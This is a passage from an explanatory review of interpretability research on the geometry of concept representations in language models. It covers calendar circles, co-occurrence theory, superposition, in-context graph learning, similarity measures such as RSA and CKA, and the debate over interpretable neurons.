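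These figures show only that the years come in the right order. Modell and colleagues found that distances on the curve did not match the number of years between dates, because recent years were too far apart. When they instead measured time as $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, using the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between the two sets of distances rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as 1900 to 1910. An efficient code would similarly give recent years more space if text mentioned them more often, though Modell and colleagues did not test that explanation. They chose the logarithm after the simpler scale had failed, so the fit needs confirming on other models.

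For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues used an OpenAI model that turns a passage of text into 3,072 numbers. The dates formed a loop, and distance along it correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. The colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence that distances matched was weak. In both cases they had to keep only the first few principal components to get a fit, and the components they dropped often had clear structure too. They suspect that the model's similarities reflect more than position in the calendar or on the colour wheel. The method's flexibility is a weakness, since the researcher chooses both how to measure distance within the concept and how many components to keep.

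Flat plots don't show the full shape of the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, which weave up and down in a third dimension. One possible reason for this bending is that it is useful. The next layer begins with a linear step, which can only add up multiples of the coordinates, and this step can compute more functions of the day or month when the curve bends through more dimensions. A second explanation doesn't require the bending to be useful.

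### How co-occurrence makes a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and learns only from which words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. The relevant statistic is

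$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

The score is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would have it, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec effectively learns the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. The $\mu$th coordinate of word $i$ is then

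$$w_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|},$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the entry for word $i$ in the $\mu$th eigenvector. Short codes keep only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

An invented example with four seasons shows where the circle comes from. Give each season a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons on either side and 0.1 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

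$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above shifted by one place, because the score depends only on the interval between two seasons. Multiply the table by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, which contrasts winter with summer, and the result is $(0.9, 0, -0.9, 0)$. That list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue. The other two are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 1.9, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, with 0.3. After scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue, the codes are:

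| | Eigenvalue 1.9 | Eigenvalue 0.9 | Eigenvalue 0.9 | Eigenvalue 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0 | 0.274 |
| Spring | 0.689 | 0 | 0.671 | −0.274 |
| Summer | 0.689 | −0.671 | 0 | 0.274 |
| Autumn | 0.689 | 0 | −0.671 | −0.274 |

The first coordinate is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The next two are a cosine and a sine of the time of year with equal eigenvalues, so they place the seasons at equal steps around a circle of radius 0.671. The last coordinate raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle slightly out of its plane.

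The circle depends on the pattern of the scores. If every pair of different seasons scored 0.3, the eigenvalues would be 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. No two components would stand out, and all the seasons would be equally far apart, as items are when each has its own perpendicular direction.

The same reasoning works for any number of items in a cycle. If co-occurrence depends only on the interval, the eigenvectors are waves that fit a whole number of times around the cycle, and each wave comes as a cosine and a sine with equal eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores of months and of years in Wikipedia fall off roughly exponentially with the interval. For a cycle of many items whose scores fall off in this way, they derive the size of the $n$th wave as

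$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades. The slowest wave is the largest, so the first two components show a circle. But this formula always makes the second wave at least half as large as the first, so it also predicts the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw in the third dimension.

Because years don't wrap around, the slowest wave separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together they draw an open curve. For places, the leading components vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues computed these components for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states, and found similar patterns in word embeddings and in a large language model.

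Their proofs cover word2vec-style embeddings, and the match with language models has been observed but not proved. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) partly connects the two. It reports that the average attention between words in real models correlates strongly with how often the words co-occur. Each layer would then keep mixing in information according to co-occurrence.

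*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument beyond lines and circles by deriving the geometry for any symmetry in the statistics. In Bach's chorales, a model in which transposing or inverting a pair of chords leaves their co-occurrence unchanged accounts for 82% of the co-occurrence structure, and the symmetry predicts the layout of the chord codes. The positions of celestial objects estimated from text about the night sky roughly matched their true positions on a sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the two. This fit is loose but within the range that the theory predicts for a sample of that size.

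### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the month circle comes from lists and date ranges, in which "January" stands next to "February". They took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia and removed every entry for one month with another, to imitate text in which no sentence mentions two months. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the removed entries. The plot omits "May" because it is also an ordinary verb.

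The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". "December" and "January" therefore appear with similar words, even if they never appear together.

To see the size of the effect with the invented seasons, we can add ten other words for each season, such as "snow" for winter, with the same scores of 1 for the same season, 0.4 for a neighbouring one and 0.1 for the opposite one. We then set every score among the four season names to zero and keep only the four largest components. The inner product is still 0.34 for neighbouring seasons and 0.08 for opposite ones, and the circle keeps 92% of its radius. The deletion mainly affects smaller components, which the short codes leave out.

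Adding more seasonal words increases the eigenvalues for the time of year, but the number of entries for pairs of months stays at 144. Karkada and colleagues prove that, in the limit, deleting these entries has no effect on the leading components. In the Wikipedia data, a handful of strongly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not.

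This is good evidence that the month circle doesn't depend on months appearing side by side. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the deletion took place in a table of word statistics. A stricter test would train a language model on text without those sentences.

### Trees from the same statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the method to categories from WordNet in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. WordNet is a database that arranges categories in a tree, where an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. Co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the tree.

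The numbers from the seasons can illustrate this too. Among the words bird, fish, flower and tree, let the two animals score 0.4 with each other, the two plants score 0.4 with each other, and every animal score 0.1 with every plant. The eigenvalues are now 1.6, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The first eigenvector again has the same value for every word. The second, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, separates animals from plants, and the last two separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Nava and Wyart prove that in any regular binary tree, apart from components that vary only with a word's level, the main components separate broad branches first and finer ones later.

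Some eigenvalues are equal here too. A plot of only the last two components would put the four words at the corners of a square, which could pass for a circle. Engels and colleagues did choose the components that showed their circles most clearly, usually the second and third, but the order of the items rules out this kind of accident. Seven points can go round a circle in 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one of them matches the calendar.

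Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. They compared the leading components that the theory predicts with those of word2vec embeddings and of the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Both matched the theory much better than with shuffled words.

Kiho Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch had earlier explained tree-like geometry by its function. Steering a model from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal it mentions without making it more or less likely to mention an animal. On that view, whatever distinguishes "bird" from "animal" should be perpendicular to "animal", and in Gemma it nearly is. Nava and Wyart computed the same angles for codes built from co-occurrence alone and found that they were also close to 90 degrees.

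We therefore can't tell from the angles which of the two accounts is correct. Nava and Wyart conclude that function does not drive this organisation, but their results support only the weaker claim that function isn't needed to explain it. They also excluded ambiguous words and used each word's output vector, which is the same in every sentence.

### When overlap helps

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of how features share a space, leads one to expect different arrangements. It studied small networks, and in most of them the features were rare and unrelated. Any overlap between the directions of two such features causes interference, because one feature sets off a faint false signal for the other. The networks limited this interference by spreading the directions out into regular shapes, or by pointing pairs of them in opposite directions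 and cutting off the negative signals.

Under the superposition hypothesis, it hardly matters where each feature is placed. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the weekday circle contradicts this. Superposition doesn't explain why the weekdays are in order, though it could accommodate their being similar to one another, or even lying in one plane. The post concludes that interpretability needs new concepts, perhaps even a theory that replaces superposition.

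Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that a smaller repair is enough in this case. They kept the 2022 type of network but trained it on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia articles, and the network had to reproduce the record after squeezing it into fewer dimensions. If $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction is

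$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_i$ is an adjustable constant. The sum in the middle is the interference. Interference between unrelated features is noise. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so a positive overlap between them lets each help reconstruct the other. If all twelve months appear, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, because the months are arranged in a circle.

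Words connected with the Beatles show the effect. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very poorly. In ordinary passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction 81% of the time. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative constant and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal, so the 2022 mechanism still operates alongside the helpful overlap.

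How a network arranges its features depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues gave a small network 12 features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features on a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, favours the circle. Keeping 10,000 features apart by filtering takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while projecting them onto the 1,000 strongest patterns in the data takes only 1,000.

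The two statistical accounts differ on whether the circle remains when many dimensions are available. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, it remains with any number of dimensions, because the inner products of the codes match the co-occurrence table. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, it fades as words get their own directions, which happens to the months before the Roman numerals. Language models learn to predict other words, which is closer to word2vec than to copying an input, so the circle is more likely to remain in them. Neither group tested this by training language models of different widths.

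Prieto and colleagues also found a second origin that doesn't depend on correlations. They trained a network on the 1,000 largest US cities to predict whether one city lies, for example, north-west of another. Each pair appeared only once, so the names carried no pattern of co-occurrence. The network learned the map anyway, because subtracting coordinates solves the task. A probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the locations of others with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A circle or map in a language model could come from either source, and its shape alone isn't enough to tell which.

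### Rearranging codes within a prompt

Text in the prompt can also shape the codes. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", to random places on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting sequence of words without describing the grid.

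With a short sequence, the codes reflected the words' ordinary meanings. As the sequence grew, the average codes in the deeper layers came to form the grid. In a similar experiment, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours on a ring. The codes for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26, matching their assigned positions.

Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the codes of neighbouring words:

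$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average code for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the prompt grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions improved sharply. The codes did not all collapse into one point, which would have given an energy of zero.

When the words already had a strong arrangement, the new one formed alongside it. Park and colleagues put the seven weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order. The calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With a long enough prompt, the model still predicted the scrambled neighbours well, so the largest components aren't necessarily the ones relevant to the prediction.

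The mathematics is similar to that of the seasons. For a given spread, the arrangement with the least energy uses the slowest waves on the graph, which on a ring are a sine and a cosine. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) traces the effect to a general bias in language models towards such slow patterns.

Simple mixing would be enough to produce such a bias. Suppose ten words on a ring start with random codes, and each layer replaces a word's code with half of itself plus half of the average of its two neighbours. After four layers, the slowest wave around the ring keeps 67% of its size, the second slowest 18%, and the third about 1%, so what remains is mostly a circle. Attention could do some of this mixing, since the word just before "apple" in the prompt is always one of its neighbours in the graph. The codes might then take the shape of the graph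 without the model inferring the graph as a whole.

Park and colleagues argue against the simplest form of copying, in which the model repeats any neighbour it has already seen, because its accuracy doesn't rise as that would predict. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two different graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the model represented both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of directions, which is hard to explain by copying local steps. The researchers conclude that the model both infers structure and copies.

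A model may arrange its codes to match a structure in the prompt but make little use of that arrangement later. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compared models that were continuing a walk on a graph with models that received the walk in a user's message and had to answer from it. The codes took the shape of the graph about equally well in both cases, but the models did much worse in the second.

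### Choosing the geometry in advance

If text statistics can produce a geometry without a task that needs it, the geometry might appear before the skill that uses it. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, found this order in copies of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved during training. The arrangements of numbers, months and hours reached half their final strength by 21 billion tokens of text. The ability to answer questions such as "three months after March" reached half its final level only after 84 billion or 630 billion tokens, depending on the concept. This timing fits the idea that the shapes come from word statistics better than the idea that they come from the task, although it doesn't rule out some other early use for them.

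Hong and colleagues also imposed a shape on number codes by training small models from scratch with an extra term in the training objective. The term pulled the code for each number towards its own point on a helix, a shape that combines circles of several sizes with a straight line. In a model with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in its training text, the term raised accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. Assigning the same points to the wrong numbers gave no gain, so the improvement came from the arrangement, not the extra training signal.

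The right shape depends on the task. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on a mixture of operations, the helix helped with addition and subtraction at the earlier stages of training but made multiplication worse by 9 to 12 percentage points. They also tried simple shapes for 36 kinds of concept, including circles for cycles and trees for categories. Apart from cases where the shape revealed the answer, only numbers and months showed reliable gains.

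## Comparing similarity structures between networks, and what the scores hide

The weekday circle in GPT-2 lies in a 768-dimensional space, and the one in Mistral 7B lies in a 4,096-dimensional space. The coordinates of the two spaces don't correspond, so researchers can't subtract one model's code for Tuesday from the other's. But they can compare the distance between Tuesday and Friday in one model with the same distance in the other. Neuroscientists developed this method to compare brain recordings with one another and with computer models.

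### From two tables to one score

Suppose one network puts the four seasons at the corners of a square, each a distance of 1 from the centre:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 1.414 | 2 | 1.414 |
| Spring | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |
| Autumn | 1.414 | 2 | 1.414 | 0 |

A second network puts them on a line, one unit apart:

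| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Spring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Autumn | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the six distances above the diagonal of each table in the same order. The square gives 1.414, 2, 1.414, 1.414, 2, 1.414, and the line gives 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1. The score is the correlation between the two lists, here 0.32. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which gives 0.45. Both scores would be 1 without the distance between winter and autumn, which are neighbours on the square but at opposite ends of the line.

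Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead of distances. It first subtracts each network's average code, so that both sets of points are centred on zero. It then computes the inner product of every pair of codes, including each code with itself, which gives a table $K$ for one network and $L$ for the other. The score is

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

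On the square, each season has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. On the line, the centred positions are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so winter and autumn, at the two ends, have an inner product of −2.25. The numerator is 8, the two sums in the denominator are 8 and 25, and the score is $8/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.57.

Of the 8 in the numerator, 5 come from the diagonal, where each season is compared with itself. Every item resembles itself in every network, so this part of the score reveals little about how the items are arranged. In large networks, it can dominate the score. If two unrelated networks gave 100 words random codes in 4,096 dimensions, all the codes in each network would be nearly perpendicular, and CKA would be about 0.98. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses a corrected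 version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for the score expected by chance. The corrected score for the seasons is 0.28.

They also calibrate each score by shuffling, a procedure they take from Gröger and colleagues. The idea is to keep both sets of points but break the link between them, for example by comparing one network's "winter" with the other's "summer". Hu and colleagues do this 200 times and record the score each time. They add the real score to the list and take a high quantile of the whole list as a threshold $\gamma$. The calibrated score is

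$$\rho_{\text{cal}} = \frac{\max(0,\ \rho_{\text{obs}} - \gamma)}{\rho_{\max} - \gamma},$$

where $\rho_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $\rho_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A CKA of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.63, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

The seasons example would fail this test. Of the 24 ways to label the four points on the line, 16 match the square exactly as well as the correct labels do, so an RSA score of 0.32 on four items is no evidence of a shared arrangement.

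### What 23 language models share

Hu and colleagues compared 23 open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. In one comparison, they took 40 words, with 100 Wikipedia passages for each, and tested whether two models arrange the 100 codes for the same word similarly. In another, they put groups of 100 words into the same sentence and compared how the models arrange the words.

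At matching depths, such as halfway through each model, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models in both comparisons, dropping modestly near the last layers. Language models agreed clearly more with each other than with word2vec or GloVe, a similar method. Agreement between language models also fell when Hu and colleagues scrambled the words of the prompts. They conclude that co-occurrence can't account for the shared arrangement. This conclusion is too strong, because word2vec and GloVe capture only which words appear near each other. Language models also learn from word order and much longer stretches of text, and those statistics could produce the extra agreement.

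The more novel result concerns context. Hu and colleagues gave about 1,000 words first in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and then in prompts that brought out one aspect, such as the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The displacement of word $w$ is the difference between its two codes:

$$\phi(w) = r(w, \text{new prompt}) - r(w, \text{neutral prompt}).$$

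A prompt shifted different words in different ways, and the direction in which these displacements varied most accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less than others, and concrete words tended to deviate less from the average direction than abstract ones. Both tendencies were weak, with correlations between about −0.2 and −0.4.

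The displacements are nevertheless alike across models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word moves in a second model by averaging that model's movements for other words, weighted by how similarly the words move in the first model. For example, if "apple" moves much like "pear" and "plum" in the first model, the prediction for "apple" in the second is based mainly on how "pear" and "plum" move there. They did this for a fifth of the words, using Qwen2.5-7B as the first model and each of three models from other families as the second. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights. This is better evidence than a high CKA, which can occur for many reasons, because accurate predictions require the first model's similarities to be right about particular words.

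Agreement on the displacements also rises with ability. Hu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-32B, their best performer, as the reference. Across the other models, CKA with the reference correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Its correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.31, which could easily be chance. Huh and colleagues proposed in their "Platonic representation hypothesis" that models converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow, but in these data agreement tracked ability more closely than size.

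The evidence that ability matters more than size is weak, though. MMLU scores were missing for the six Pythia models, which leaves 16 models to compare with the reference. With so few, the plausible range runs from about 0.46 to 0.92 for the correlation with ability and from about −0.22 to 0.70 for the correlation with size. Five of the 16 are smaller versions of the reference model, so they aren't independent cases. A second measure, which checks whether the displacements vary in the same way across words, gave 0.81 for ability and 0.67 for size. Hu and colleagues also note that better models tend to have better training data, which could explain the pattern on its own.

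### The same numbers in different places

In *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), the same researchers focused on one set of concepts, the numbers 1 to 9. They put the numbers in sentences that called for different operations, such as counting apples, adding, comparing two numbers or naming the next one. They compared the codes across these tasks in four models, including GPT-2 and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics.

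The main tool, Procrustes analysis, shifts, rotates and uniformly rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, then reports the squared distance that remains. Between tasks, this remainder averaged about 0.010. With the numbers shuffled, it was 0.077 to 0.273. The shuffled figure is needed because any two sets of nine roughly equidistant points will fit each other after a suitable rotation. The comparison leaves out the tasks about odd and prime numbers, which had a different structure.

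This common arrangement lies in largely separate parts of the space for different tasks. In the mathematical model, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. For "the number after" and "the number before", two closely related tasks, the figure was 36% to 42%. A linear map could still convert most tasks' codes into one another. So when the task changes, a number keeps its relations to the other numbers but not its position. Someone who compared only the raw coordinates would conclude that the model had several unrelated codes for "three", even though the distance tables show a common arrangement across tasks.

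### Confounds, and measures that disagree

Two networks can have matching tables because they respond to different things that happen to occur together. For example, four photographs might show a cow and a sheep on grass, and a car and a van on a road. One network responds only to whether the picture shows an animal, and another responds only to the background. Both put the animal pictures at one point and the vehicle pictures at another, so RSA and CKA are both 1. If the pictures are instead a cow on grass, a cow on a road, a car on grass and a car on a road, RSA drops to −0.5 and CKA to 0, although neither network has changed.

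In *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, Dujmović and colleagues showed the same effect in image classifiers. Confounds in a set of images produced high RSA scores between systems that classified objects in quite different ways. Comparing against shuffled items doesn't guard against this, because shuffling removes the confound along with the correct pairing. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing items whose properties vary independently, but only for the properties they have thought of. Hu and colleagues did this for two properties in their study of context, picking words so that concreteness and the number of close neighbours were almost uncorrelated.

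The many similarity measures also disagree with each other. Comparing the square and line arrangements of the seasons gave a score of 0.32, 0.45, 0.57 or 0.28, depending on the measure. The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, tests many measures on networks for which the right answer is known, for instance because some learned from true labels and others from partly random ones. No measure performs best on every test.

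This disagreement arises partly because the measures ignore different kinds of differences. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compared layers of 58 image classifiers by fitting one layer's codes to another's with three kinds of map. The first could only rotate or reflect the codes, the second could also rescale them all by one factor, and the third could stretch each direction separately. Each added freedom improved the fit, so two layers could look different under the first map and nearly identical under the third.

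They then compared the standard measures with these fits, using only the simplest networks in their set. CKA and RSA both followed the second kind of fit closely, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.91. A third measure, which keeps only the directions with the most variation, followed it less well, at 0.65. CKA and RSA therefore usually give similar results for such networks. Choosing between them matters less than deciding to ignore rotation and count stretching as a real difference.

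### Rotation and the dispute over neurons

In the first season network, one neuron could carry the contrast between winter and summer and another the contrast between spring and autumn, with winter at (1, 0) and spring at (0, 1). Rotating the square by 45 degrees moves winter to (0.707, 0.707) and spring to (−0.707, 0.707), so both neurons now respond to every season. The distances don't change, so RSA and CKA give the two versions a perfect score. Comparing tables therefore cannot show whether single neurons carry a network's content.

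That question became a lively dispute in late 2026 over the neurons inside the feed-forward part of each layer. Each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own total before sending it on, so a rotation would change the result. Their axes can therefore matter to the computation, unlike those of the residual stream.

For years most researchers thought the neurons were unreadable. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In one, a rater scored how well explanations fitted neurons in a small model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. In the other, an automated method found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, in which unrelated features share the same neurons.

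Cammarata now thinks that this was a mistake. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. On this account, apparent mixtures often arise as a neuron extends to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the essay, Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore.

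Two other studies support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computation as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which researchers had built to replace neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B becomes active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

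The first people to reply questioned how much this helps. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse and predictable units. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of the relevant neurons in one model at each token, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, explaining a single prediction may therefore involve more neurons as models grow.

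In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, interpretable neurons are not evidence against overlapping codes in the residual stream, where researchers found most of the circles and curves in this literature.

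A network can also be well organised without having specialised neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, after training them on 11 tasks from psychology experiments. They tried to split the activity into two parts so that deleting either part would damage one of two tasks and spare the other. In one kind of network, no choice of neurons did this. On an index of selective damage, the usual choice of neurons scored 0.00 and a search for a better choice scored 0.08. Splitting the activity after a rotation scored 0.37, and splitting it after a general linear map scored 0.47.

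They report the same order in image and language models. In the language models, a rotation separated grammar from meaning much better than splitting by neurons did. The evidence there is weaker because they tested whether sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning lay close together in the right part, rather than deleting the parts to see what failed.

These findings can all be true. Saha and colleagues looked for broad functions such as grammar, mostly in a layer's overall output, while Cammarata and the others looked for narrow concepts in feed-forward neurons. The idea that each neuron has one job could hold for a narrow concept such as "John" but not for grammar.

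### The same function with different distances

A rotation changes the neurons and keeps the distances. Other changes alter the distances and keep the function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear steps. If $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ those out of it, then the hidden code for input $x$ is $h = W_1x$ and the output is

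$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged but turns every hidden code $h$ into $Qh$.

The simplest case scales one hidden unit by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10. Do this to the first unit of the season square. Winter moves from (1, 0) to (10, 0) and summer from (−1, 0) to (−10, 0), while spring and autumn stay at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The distances become:

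| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 10.05 | 20 | 10.05 |
| Spring | 10.05 | 0 | 10.05 | 2 |
| Summer | 20 | 10.05 | 0 | 10.05 |
| Autumn | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 | 0 |

Spring is now five times closer to autumn than to summer. The network's outputs match the original's for every possible input, yet RSA between the two networks is 0.09 and CKA is 0.71.

A network's hidden codes can take almost any arrangement while it still performs its task. Braun and colleagues gave a network items from a tree of categories and chose weights that arranged the hidden codes in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved the task perfectly. In a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits, they reshaped the codes for 1,024 images into two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by a positive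 factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor also leaves the network's function unchanged.

Trained networks don't end up with arbitrary similarity structures, so something must limit this freedom. Braun and colleagues tested three candidates and found that only noise in the weights does so. Doing well on new data doesn't constrain the structure because it depends only on the output. Noise in the inputs doesn't either, because it affects the output only through the product $W_2W_1$.

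The scaled unit shows why. Suppose its outgoing weight was 1 and is now 0.1, and add an error of 0.05 to it. The code for winter multiplies that error. In the original network, the output for winter is off by 0.05, but in the scaled one it is off by 0.5. An error in the incoming weight now does less harm, because it passes through an outgoing weight of only 0.1 and shifts the output by 0.005 instead of 0.05. But the sum of the squared errors still goes up, from 0.005 to about 0.25. If the unit's scale is $a$ and its outgoing weight $1/a$, the cost is proportional to

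$$a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2},$$

which is smallest at $a = 1$. In the full network, with the noise suitably scaled, the expected loss grows with $\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$, the total size of the hidden codes for the training inputs $X$ plus that of the outgoing weights. Any uneven stretch away from the best balance raises this sum.

Rotating the hidden codes and undoing the rotation in $W_2$ changes neither term. Robustness to weight noise therefore determines the whole similarity structure but not the rotation. In such a linear network, the distances between codes would reflect the task, while individual neurons could still be arbitrary mixtures.

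A penalty on the size of all the weights also singles out one table of distances, but generally a different one, because this penalty applies to the incoming weights rather than to the codes they produce. The two tables match if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Otherwise, two networks can compute the same function and still get an imperfect RSA score, even though the training data fully determine the distances in each.

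The proofs cover only linear networks with one hidden layer. In the digit networks, Braun and colleagues found that versions with rescaled or superfluous units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals did, which fits the theory. No one has proved a similar result for large language models. But if training allowed such models' codes to be stretched at random, 23 of them would be unlikely to agree as well as Hu and colleagues found. The agreement suggests that some pressure limits which codes training produces, though it may not be the pressure described by the theory.

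### When similar codes guarantee similar function

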